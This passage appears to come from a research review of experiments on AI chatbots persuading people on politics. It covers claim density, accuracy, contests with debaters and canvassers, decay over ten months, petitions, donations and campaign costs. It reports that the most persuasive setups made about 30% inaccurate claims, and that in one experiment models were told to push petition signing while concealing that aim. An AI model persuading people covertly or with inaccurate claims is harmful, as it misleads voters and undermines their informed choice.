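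Claim density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion across all conditions, and for 75% among the companies' models. But it explains little of the reward model's effect. Filtering with the reward model added only about 1.2 claims per conversation with the open models. At 0.3 percentage points per claim, that would increase persuasion by less than 0.4 points, but the measured gain was 2.3. The reward model was evidently selecting for something besides the number of claims, perhaps facts that answered the participant's objection.

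A more direct test is to remove the facts. The earlier figures from Lin and colleagues imply that this reduced their chatbots' effect by more than half in Canada and by more than three-quarters in Poland.

Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 chatbot claims from 0 to 100. The average was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. To check the model's ratings, they hired two professional fact-checkers to review 198 messages, and the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with the model's at 0.84. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so it is less certain that the model's ratings were as reliable for the other chatbots.

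The most persuasive set-ups were also among the least accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The post-training that made GPT-4o more persuasive also cut its share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points. In the most persuasive set-ups, the models made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or about seven, were inaccurate. The averages across all set-ups were 5.6 claims per conversation and 16% inaccurate, or about one inaccurate claim.

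Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues claim that the falsehoods made the AI persuasive, as an expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain pointed out. Hackenburg and colleagues did test the idea by telling the largest Llama model to make things up. The model became no more persuasive, but the test was weak because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. In a more useful check, they found that among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive.

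Errors therefore seem to be a by-product of producing many facts, since a model that must give 25 facts about a minor policy will probably run out of ones it knows well. Greater accuracy does not always make a model less persuasive. Training open models on persuasive conversations raised their share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and barely changed their persuasiveness. In the 2026 contest with people, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

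Lin and colleagues also found that in the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots arguing for the candidate on the right made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the candidate on the left. Vargiu and Nai write in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the difference appeared across language models and persisted even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. They attribute it to imbalances in the models' knowledge. The experiments cannot show whether the inaccuracy helped or hurt the candidates on the right, because the main results compare one side's chatbot with the other's. Still, rival parties that give the same model the same instructions may not get arguments of the same quality.

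### Earlier contests between AI and people

If persuasion depends on producing many relevant facts quickly, AI should be more persuasive than even highly skilled people. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted this in 2025, when the evidence was mixed.

Two early experiments favoured AI. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had people discuss politics over several rounds with either GPT-4 or another person, and in one version GPT-4 also had personal information about the participant. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who could earn a bonus for persuading well. The 708 participants were taking a quiz, and the study measured whether they gave the answer the persuader wanted. The human persuaders in both experiments were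 ordinary members of online panels, so beating them is a modest achievement. Someone who is unsure of a quiz answer also has less reason to resist persuasion than someone with a political opinion.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined these two studies with five others, covering 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. It divided each difference in averages by the standard deviation so that results on different scales could be pooled. On average, AI was more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is half a point, with a 95% interval from about 1 point behind to 2 points ahead.

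This average describes the individual studies poorly, so it does not establish that AI and people are equally persuasive. About three-quarters of the variation in results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message rather than a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Two measured only how persuasive readers found a message, which is a poor guide to whether it changes their minds. Nearly half of the participants came from Chen and colleagues' two experiments, which compared chatbots with campaign advertisements and videos.

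When Hölbling and colleagues accounted for the model, topic and format together, AI did much better in conversations than in single messages. They warn that this analysis fits many factors to only 12 results and may be picking up noise. Their search for studies ended in May 2025. The meta-analysis shows that AI has no advantage over people that holds across all models and formats. It doesn't show how a recent model would do in conversation against skilled persuaders.

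### Debaters, canvassers and the winners of a tournament

The 2026 study tested that. Its current title, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, is narrower than its June title. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three studies of attitudes towards ten British policies, including keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and abolishing the limit on child benefits for larger families. Participants did not know whether they were typing to a person or a machine. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, and all were instructed to put information first.

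The researchers recruited three groups of skilled persuaders to compete with the AI. To find the first, they held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 members of the public tried to persuade strangers in 9,475 conversations, and they invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI. The second group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which policies to argue about. The third group was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

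| Persuaders (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | People; conversations | Pay | Preparation | Effect against control, pp | AI's lead, pp (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132; 1,108 | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87; 993 | £24 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice; about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
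| Elite debaters | 56; 1,030 | £30 an hour; same prizes; about £8.50 per conversation | 3 weeks' notice; 8 hours' paid research; 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19; 975 | £140 an hour; same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The selected laypeople and the debaters earned a larger bonus per conversation the better they did relative to the AI, so they had a direct reason to try to beat it. The pay for random laypeople followed the scheme Schoenegger and colleagues had used.

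The debaters were nearly twice as persuasive as random members of the public, but that wasn't enough to match the AI. More surprisingly, the canvassers, who persuade people for a living, did about as well as the tournament's best amateurs. However, they were used to talking to people, and here they had to type.

To check whether any individual persuader matched the AI, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each person in the first two studies. This gave 318 estimates, including two each for the 43 debaters who took part twice. The highest was 9.9 pp, below the AI's average of 13.9 pp. Nobody held more than a few dozen conversations, so the method pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average to avoid mistaking luck for skill. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 beat the AI by a nominally significant margin, but chance alone would produce about 16 such results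 if everyone were exactly as good as the AI.

The AI led on all ten policies, by between 3.0 and 9.6 pp. Its lead was larger among people who initially opposed the policy. It was 8.7 pp at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 pp at the 75th. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

### Coaching the people and slowing the machine

Two further tests bear on why the AI won. If its advantage lay in a technique, people might be able to learn it. In the second study, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, see its instructions, and reread their own earlier conversations, which were marked with how far each participant had moved. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point.

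The debaters followed the coaching, writing messages that were 19% longer and making 54% more factual claims. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 pp, which could easily be chance (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). The coached debaters' effect of 9.7 pp was the highest of any human group, but the AI's was still 4.1 pp higher.

The other test limited the AI to roughly the human debaters' message length and speed. In the first study, debaters had written 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words and started almost at once. In the second study, the researchers held one group of AI persuaders to about 51 words per message and made them wait about 92 seconds before replying.

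The delay was easy to impose, but the length was not, because models follow word limits only loosely. The researchers corrected for this by resetting the target each day. The next target was (E − pM) ÷ (1 − p), where E is the average length they wanted, M is the models' average so far, and p is the share of conversations already collected. For example, if they wanted an average of 51 words and the models had averaged 71 over the first quarter of the sample, the new target would be (51 − 0.25 × 71) ÷ 0.75, or about 44 words. If the models then averaged 44 words for the rest of the sample, the overall average would be about 51.

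With this handicap, the AI no longer had a lead over the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 pp, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The unconstrained AI beat the constrained version by 4.2 pp.

The researchers chose at random which participants met the slow, brief AI, so the limits must have caused the loss. Message for message, the models were no better than well-prepared debaters, and they won by saying far more in the same conversation. The test can't separate the effects of length and speed, since the researchers changed both at once. A wait of a minute and a half may bore people as well as limit what they read.

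Other conditions also favoured the AI. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and stopped people from typing while they waited for a reply. They concede that this may have slowed the human persuaders. Outside the study, a campaign volunteer could paste a prepared 300-word answer in a few seconds.

### Is it the number of claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's speed matters because it lets the AI present more facts. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained AI made about 12. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. The limits lowered ratings of argument strength and of how much people felt they had learned by about 12 points each on a 0 to 100 scale, but lowered ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood by only 6 or 7. The constrained AI also seemed more human than the unconstrained one.

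The researchers also plotted the average persuasion effect against the average number of claims for 13 conditions, some with human persuaders and some with AI. A line fitted to the points has an R² of 0.89.

R² compares two sets of errors. The first set comes from guessing that every condition had the same effect, the average of all 13. The second comes from guessing each condition's effect from its number of claims, using the best-fitting line. R² is 0.89 if the squared errors in the second set add up to 11% of the total for the first. The researchers used a logarithmic scale for the number of claims, so going from 5 to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40.

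A fit this close is very unlikely to be luck, even with only 13 conditions. If the conditions are independent, a standard calculation gives a plausible range for the true R² of about 0.67 to 0.97. The same pattern held within the human conditions and within the AI conditions. After accounting for the number of claims, the analysis found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

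None of this proves that claims change minds. The conditions with more claims also had longer messages, and most had faster replies, so the number of claims would track average persuasion almost as closely if message length were the real cause. The 89% figure applies only to group averages. Averaging removes nearly all of the variation between individuals, so the figure doesn't measure how well the number of claims explains why one participant changed their mind and another did not. Within single conversations, causation may even run the other way, since an interested participant keeps the conversation going and so hears more claims.

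One comparison in the study doesn't fit well with the simplest explanation, that persuasion depends on the number of claims. Coaching gave the debaters about 1.6 extra claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that they went from about three claims to between four and five. The constrained AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Proportionally, that difference is nearly as large as the one between 12 and 37 claims, which added 4.2 percentage points to the AI's effect. Either the debaters chose better claims or people bring something to a short conversation that a count of claims misses. The results support the conclusion that more material persuades more, at least up to the amounts tested, and that facts are an important part of that material.

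### Speech, trust and public office

All of this took place in text, where an AI's speed gives it the biggest advantage. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, the AI's average reply would take two minutes, while a debater who typed 54 words in 95 seconds could have spoken more than 200. Conversation by voice would therefore slow the AI and speed up the person. The constrained condition had roughly the first effect but not the second. Rapport may also matter more in speech or face to face. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that this would change much, citing large studies in which video persuaded only slightly better than text and sympathetic listening did not make video more persuasive, but those studies did not compare people with AI.

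The persuaders and participants were also strangers to each other. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust, such as a friend, a union representative or a local doctor. Familiarity could also help AI, since participants had no established relationship with the chatbots either. Someone who has consulted the same assistant every day for two years may trust it more than any debater, but these experiments did not measure how much that trust would add to its persuasiveness.

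The researchers also didn't test politicians. Unlike a debater, a minister can promise not to raise the pension age, and voters may change their views because they believe the promise or like the minister. The ten policies weren't linked to any candidate either. A chatbot's lead of 4 or 5 percentage points over strangers in typed conversation is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against a party leader whom voters have watched for years.

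## Whether the changes last and lead to action

Nearly all the effects described so far come from answers participants gave within minutes of a conversation. Those effects matter to a governing party only if they last until people vote and also change what people do. Researchers in four of the studies went back to participants one to ten months later.

### How much remains after weeks and months

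Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the American effect remained more than a month after the conversation. The 2.9-point gap between the Harris and Trump chatbots would therefore have shrunk to about 1 point. In the British policy experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36% of the effect remained for conversations about one of ten policies, and 42% for conversations about a policy from a much longer list.

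Chen and colleagues asked 5,198 Americans about three immigration policies, including whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Five weeks later, 3,412 of them answered again. The chatbot's effect, measured on a five-point scale, had fallen from 0.363 to 0.206. The effect of a three-minute video, in which a teacher described undocumented students who could not afford college, had fallen from 0.349 to 0.196.

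The longest follow-up comes from the study comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants to answer again, usually ten months after their conversation but in some cases five. In the three studies of attitudes, 2,782 of 4,055 people responded. On the issues they rated again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's effect was still 1.5 pp larger than the human persuaders'.

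| Persuader and subject | Time since conversation | Share of effect left | Half-life if decay is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots on Harris and Trump (Lin and colleagues) | Over a month | About a third | About 3 weeks |
| GPT-4o on ten British policies (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | One month | 36% | 3 weeks |
| GPT-4o on a longer list of policies (same study) | One month | 42% | 3½ weeks |
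| Chatbot on immigration (Chen and colleagues) | Five weeks | 57% | 6 weeks |
| Teacher's video on immigration (same study) | Five weeks | 56% | 6 weeks |
| AI on ten British policies (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | Ten months (median) | 14% | 15 weeks |
| Human persuaders on the same policies (same study) | Ten months (median) | 5%, possibly none | Too uncertain |

The ten-month result helps with an old doubt about these experiments, that participants may tell researchers what they want to hear. Few people remember after ten months what number they entered on a 0 to 100 scale, and hardly anyone would still feel obliged to be polite to a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar argument. But this reasoning applies only to the 1.9 points that lasted. The other 11 points may have been real persuasion that wore off, or they may have included some politeness.

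The researchers had also wondered whether AI's effects would fade faster than those of human persuaders. AI sends long messages quickly, which leaves readers little time to think of objections, and opinions adopted without much thought tend not to last. The researchers saw no sign of faster fading, since AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did. It is unclear whether AI kept a larger share, because the interval for the human persuaders' remaining effect runs up to 1.9 pp, or about a quarter of their original effect.

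Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the follow-up, and about 30% of participants did not return. Return rates were similar for people who had talked with AI and people who had talked with a human, and AI's lead over the human persuaders remained when the researchers adjusted for who had dropped out.

### Why one rate of decay does not fit

The half-life is the time an effect takes to shrink by half. If an effect decays at a constant rate and a share s of it is left after time t, the half-life is t × ln 2 ÷ ln(1/s). In Chen and colleagues' study, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks, which gives a half-life of 5 × 0.693 ÷ 0.566, or about 6 weeks. The 14% that remained after ten months gives a half-life of about 15 weeks.

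The difference is too large to be explained by chance in the ten-month result. If AI's effect had halved every six weeks, the original 12.9 pp would have shrunk to about 0.1 pp after ten months, and if it had halved every three weeks, almost nothing would have been left. Even the bottom of the measured interval, 0.4 pp, is well above both.

One explanation is that part of the effect fades within weeks and the rest lasts. If 15% of the effect is permanent and the rest halves every two and a half weeks, about 40% remains after a month and 15% after ten months, which is close to what the two British studies found. Similarly, earlier research on newspaper opinion pieces found that about half the effect faded within ten days and the rest held steady for up to a month.

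This explanation is hard to check because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments with different models and policies, and a slowly fading part would fit them about as well as a permanent one. On the same curve, only 36% of the effect would remain after five weeks, but Chen and colleagues measured 57%. Perhaps changes in opinion last longer on immigrants' tuition fees than on British policy, or the average of three five-point questions behaves differently from a 0 to 100 scale. The chatbot itself is a less likely reason for the gap, because the effect of the teacher's video faded at almost exactly the same pace.

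None of the follow-ups lasted as long as the time between two general elections. A party that talked to voters about a policy question ten months before polling day could expect to keep about a seventh of what it gained. If the same share lasted for opinions of a well-known candidate, where the initial effect is perhaps 1 or 2 points, only a fraction of a point would remain. A party would do much better to talk to voters in the last few weeks, although Kalla and Broockman found ordinary campaigning least effective then. It could also keep talking to voters after the first conversation.

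### What repetition might add

Anyone trying to persuade voters will talk to them repeatedly if they can. Suppose that an effect shrinks to a third of its size each month, that each monthly conversation has the same effect as the first, and that the effects add up. If the first conversation moves opinion by 3 points, 1 point remains when the second takes place, so the total after the second is 4 points. The total is 4.3 after the third and 4.4 after the fourth. It levels off at 4.5, or 1.5 times the first effect, because 1 + ⅓ + ⅑ + … adds up to 1 ÷ (1 − ⅓).

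On these assumptions, monthly conversations would mostly maintain the change in opinion from the first conversation, without adding much to it. Weekly conversations would have a larger effect. At the same rate of decay, about 78% of an effect survives each week, so the total would level off at about 4.5 times the first effect.

The assumption that effects add up cannot hold for long. With daily conversations, the same sum gives 28 times the first effect, so a chatbot that moved someone by 9 points on the first day would eventually move them by more than 250 points on a 100-point scale. At some point, the chatbot must run out of arguments or the listener get bored.

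The ceiling also assumes that effects decay at a constant rate, which the follow-ups contradict. If 15% of each effect were permanent, the total after a year of monthly conversations would be about three times the first effect and still rising. The one-month results alone would fit a ceiling of 1.5 times the first effect, but the ten-month result suggests that the ceiling is higher, or that the total could keep growing until opinions reach the end of the scale. That difference matters more than any of the single-conversation results for a supplier whose chatbot people consult for years.

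In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tried to measure accumulation directly, using partisan news instead of AI. Their first experiment, in November 2017, was about legalising marijuana. In each of two surveys a week apart, some participants read a randomly assigned article, which was either against legalisation (from the conservative channel Fox News), in favour of it (from the liberal channel MSNBC), or about grocery shopping. Others could choose what to read. Those who stayed in the study gave their opinions again in a third survey.

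A single Fox News article moved opinion by about 0.14 standard deviations in the conservative direction. Two surveys later the estimate was 0.22, and the intervals overlap, so the effect had not obviously faded. The MSNBC article had no clear effect at any point. In two more experiments in July 2021, participants read or watched partisan items about breaking up large technology companies. The MSNBC text raised the number of companies people wanted to break up by 0.17 immediately and 0.24 a week later, while the Fox News text's effect had disappeared by then. The MSNBC video's effect was 0.49 at first and 0.23 after a week.

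Some effects lasted a week or more and others did not, with no pattern that predicts which will last. More than half of the participants in the 2021 text experiment did not return for the follow-up.

The first experiment found no reliable sign that two articles persuaded more than one. It was very unlikely to detect such a difference, because the researchers had divided people among nine combinations of articles, with no more than 148 people in each. The effect of two Fox News articles could have been anything from nearly six times the effect of one to a large effect in the opposite direction. Baum and colleagues calculated that a proper test would need at least 11,028 people if the second article worked as well as the first, and many more if it worked less well, which they consider more plausible. They cite an earlier experiment by the political scientist Matthew Levendusky, in which a second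 dose of partisan news added to the effect of the first, but by a smaller amount.

They conclude that experiments can probably teach us little more about accumulation, which seems too pessimistic for AI. The sample an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so if a conversation has three times the effect of a short article, a test would need about a ninth as many people, or roughly 1,200. The immediate effects in the British experiments are about three times those of a short article. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited several times 1,200 people for a single paper, though their participants discussed a different policy in each conversation within a study. They list repeated conversations as a question for future research.

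### Signing a petition

A lasting change of opinion may still not affect what a person does. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured action directly in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant talked for about seven minutes with a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6. With most participants, the model tried to get them to sign a real petition, under instructions not to reveal this aim. The petitions called for changes such as proportional representation, better treatment of pigs, and the right to work for asylum seekers. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling.

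Afterwards, everyone could sign the petition. To do so, they had to enter a name and an email address on the petition's own form and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

The persuasive conversations raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The control group received the same invitation to sign, so these differences measure what the conversation added to being asked. The researchers reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions and concluded that these effects were as large as those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, and often larger, though the experiments they reviewed varied a good deal.

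Persuasion had smaller effects on less convenient actions. In the first experiment, participants could click a screen up to 100 times to earn money for the organisation, and persuasion added 2.3 clicks. This effect was no longer statistically significant when one petition, about child poverty, was excluded. Persuasion also led participants to give the organisation 4.9 percentage points more of a small bonus.

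More surprisingly, the kinds of conversation that most raised support for the petition did not reliably produce the most signatures. They should have if persuasion worked by changing minds and changed minds led to signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differs detectably from zero.

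With so few data points, the correlations are very imprecise. By a standard calculation, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.55 in the first experiment and nearly 0.8 in the second. The eight strategies' effects on signing also varied little, from 16.2 to 23.7 pp, which makes any relation harder to detect. And because the correlations compare sets of instructions rather than individuals, the people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign.

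Comparing the instructions given to the AI provides better evidence. Telling it to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions in both experiments, as in the earlier British research. In the first experiment, this instruction raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it raised signing by about the same amount as they did. In the second, it was the least effective of the eight strategies at getting people to sign. The most effective was to describe all the strategies to the model and let it choose. Helping participants make a concrete plan for when, where and how to act came second, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones came third.

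Conditions in which participants said they had learned more also had larger effects on opinions, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. For signing, the correlations were slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. A deployer who trained a chatbot to win arguments might therefore prompt less action than the experiments on opinion suggest.

### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

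Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes what people want, from mobilisation, which gets people to act on what they already want. The petition experiments changed opinions mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, and increased signing mainly among those who had.

Supporters had less room to move on the opinion scale, but Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this and concluded that it did not explain the pattern. The analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the overall effect on signing. However, Lin and colleagues similarly found that chatbots made a candidate's existing supporters in the United States more likely to say they would vote, though they did not find this consistently in Canada or Poland.

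AI is also good at winning over opponents, at least while the conversation lasts. In the contest with skilled human persuaders, 48% of participants who initially opposed the policy supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups. But a party would first have to get opponents to talk to the AI, and the follow-up suggests that it would then have to work to keep their support.

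A party in office has less need to win converts than its rivals do. Because it won the last election, it usually has enough sympathisers to win again if they all vote. Its usual problem is that some of them are disappointed and stay at home. The party can often identify these people from membership lists and earlier canvassing, and they are more likely than opponents to answer its messages.

Suppose a constituency has 40,000 people who lean towards the governing party and 40,000 who lean towards its rival, and 60% of each group votes. Each party gets 24,000 votes. If a chatbot raises turnout among the governing party's supporters by 2 percentage points, the party wins by 800 votes. To win by the same margin through persuasion, it would have to convert 400 of the rival's 24,000 voters, or one in 60, since each convert takes a vote from the rival and adds one to the governing party. A convert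 is worth twice as much as a mobilised supporter, but probably costs much more to find and persuade.

Mobilisation also needs a less durable effect, because the conversation only has to influence people until they act. A petition signature counts even if the signer soon forgets the petition, and a vote counts until the next election. People who vote by post could fill in their ballots while still talking to the chatbot.

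Incumbents do not necessarily gain more than challengers. A challenger has supporters too, and if both parties raised turnout by the same amount in this constituency, they would tie again. Getting supporters to vote is also harder than getting them to sign a petition. Many people who would happily sign a petition have never heard of it, whereas nearly everyone knows when there is a general election, and party sympathisers who still don't vote may have firm reasons.

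### Giving money to charity

In their fourth study comparing AI with skilled people, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI was also better at getting people to act. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade participants by text to donate to the same charity. Participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give.

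People who talked with the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of the bonus than a control group did, and people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 points more. The difference between the AI and the canvasser was 14.7 points (interval 11.3 to 18.1), or about 15 pence a person. More people gave something after talking with the AI, and those who gave also gave more.

The AI was told to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. These differ from facts about how serious a problem is, and that may be why a fact-based approach worked here. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven techniques the researchers asked about, by the widest margin on helping them form a plan to act. Because the AI was rated higher on everything, the ratings may just reflect a general feeling that it had convinced them.

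About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and made the choice again. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect this time. The AI's lead had fallen to 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so at most about a third of the original lead can have survived. The charity kept the money from the first round, but it would have had to ask again to get more. So would a party that depends on repeated acts from its supporters, such as monthly donations or a vote every few years.

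Giving up a few pence from a bonus received minutes earlier is also a very small sacrifice for participants. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to large donations or to a choice between candidates.

### Whether anyone has checked the votes

No academic study appears to have used official records to measure whether people voted after an LLM tried to persuade them, or to have measured how they voted. The evidence on elections consists of people's stated intentions and their later reports of what they did.

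The closest research tests chatbots that inform voters without taking sides, and its results are mixed. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, a chatbot that answered questions from California's official guide to the November 2024 referendums, and randomly assigned voters to use either it or an ordinary digital version of the guide. BallotBot helped people answer detailed questions and made them less overconfident, but it had no clear effect on reported turnout or vote choice. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, in which people who used a similar chatbot before the 2024 general election reported a stronger intention to vote. Intention is easier to raise than turnout, and neither chatbot was designed to help one side win, as a party's chatbot would be.

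Self-reports are a particularly weak measure of turnout because people tend to say they voted when they did not. Talking to a chatbot about the importance of voting could increase this overreporting by making people more embarrassed to admit that they did not vote.

Researchers could measure effects on turnout better by using public registers, which in the United States record who voted, though not for whom. They could randomly assign registered voters to a conversation that encourages them to vote or to a neutral one, then check the registers after the election. If half of the control group voted, the study would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in turnout of 3 percentage points, and about 39,000 in each to detect a rise of 1 point. The British policy experiments together had nearly as many participants as the larger study would need.

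The choice of candidate is harder to check because the ballot is secret. Researchers would have to randomly assign whole precincts to be offered the chatbot or not and compare the official results, as Coppock, Green and Porter did with advertisements. A precinct's result would move only if a good share of its voters had talked with the chatbot, and researchers could not pay them all to talk with it.

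## What it costs to reach voters outside an experiment

Requiring people to watch a message makes it look more persuasive than it would be in a campaign. Chen and colleagues told participants to pay careful attention to the campaign video, whereas people at home might look at their phones while it plays. A campaign also has to find its own audience.

The December 2025 essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that research has focused too much on how persuasive a message is and too little on how many people see it. Some content reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but very few messages are tens of times as persuasive as the average one. If 5 million people saw an ordinary message and it persuaded 1% of them, it would persuade 50,000 people. A message three times as persuasive that reached only 100,000 people would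 persuade 3,000.

The figures for chatbots fit this argument. In the British policy experiments, the most persuasive set-up had 1.7 times the effect of the average one. The audiences that Chen and colleagues considered range from 110,000 people on a survey panel to 42 million viewers on YouTube, nearly 400 times as many.

The argument is weaker when ordinary messages do almost nothing, because a chatbot would need to persuade only one person in 100 to be a hundred times as persuasive as a message that persuades one in 10,000. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the persuasive effect of campaign contact in general elections was zero, so a chatbot could in principle be a hundred times as persuasive as a leaflet. Chen and colleagues' estimate of what chatbots cost depends on a gap of that size.

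### The estimate

Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of changing one person's mind by dividing the price of reaching a person by the chance of persuading them. They started from their immigration experiment, in which the video and the chatbot each raised support by about 5 percentage points, measured five weeks later.

The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's experimental effect would remain if a campaign ran it as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer because real campaigns often achieve very little and experts tend to overrate persuasion. That leaves an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one viewer in 2,000. Practitioners told them that such advertisements cost about $50 per 1,000 views during the 2024 campaign, so the 2,000 views needed to persuade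 one viewer would cost about $100.

For chatbots, the researchers tried three ways of finding people to talk to. In February 2025, they spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat with an AI. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks, but only 55 conversations in which the person typed anything. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about 5 cents for running the model. In March, they also offered a $1 gift card. They spent $96.35 on advertisements and $168 on gift cards for 102 conversations, or $2.64 each including the model. The third option was Prolific, the survey panel used in their experiments, which costs $2.39 per conversation. They assumed that every conversation would have the full effect of 5 percentage points, so persuading one person takes 20 conversations.

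| Method (Chen and colleagues) | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed effect, pp | Cost per persuaded voter | Projected reach | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 | 42 million viewers in a month | 21,000 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 | Not projected | Not projected |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement and $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 | 1.1 million conversations | 57,000 |
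| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 | 110,000 panel members | 5,500 |

The paid invitation on Meta reached 8,253 people, of whom 73, or 0.9%, typed at least two statements to the chatbot. If 130 million people, about half of American adults, saw the same invitation and responded at the same rate, about 1.1 million would talk to the chatbot and 5% of them would change their minds, which is where the figure of 57,000 comes from. In a state with 6 million adults, showing the invitation to half of them would persuade about 1,300. Chen and colleagues say these estimates may be too high, because people respond better to a university than to other sponsors.

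The cost of $53 per persuaded voter is based on everyone who typed at least one statement, but the projection of 57,000 persuaded voters includes only those who typed two. If both figures include only people who typed two statements, the cost rises to about $73 per persuaded voter, or about $4.2 million for all 57,000.

Chen and colleagues conclude that chatbots may be cheaper per voter but that ordinary advertising is much easier to scale up. The point about scale fits Prolific, which would run out of people after 5,500 had changed their minds. It fits Meta less well, since their projection for Meta is higher than their projection for a month of YouTube advertising.

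### Applying the same discount to both

In their published comparison, Chen and colleagues cut the advertisement's effect to 1% of its experimental size but leave the chatbot's at 100%. They acknowledge this, but their result depends on it. Only the first row of the table below is theirs; the others are recalculations that use their prices and the same 5 percentage points.

| Share of the experimental effect that survives | Advertisement, cost per persuaded voter | Chatbot, cost per persuaded voter |
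|---|---|---|
| Advertisement 1%, chatbot 100% (as published) | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| Advertisement 14%, chatbot 100% | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| Both 14% | $7 | $341 to $526 |
| Both 1% | $100 | $4,780 to $7,360 |

With the experts' median answer, the ranking reverses, and the cheapest chatbot costs about seven times as much as advertisements, even if it loses none of its effect outside the experiment. Under that same assumption, advertisements match the chatbot's cost once they keep a little over 2% of their effect. If both lose the same share of their effect, chatbots cost 48 to 74 times as much as advertisements, because the two were equally persuasive in the experiment and a conversation costs that many times as much as a view.

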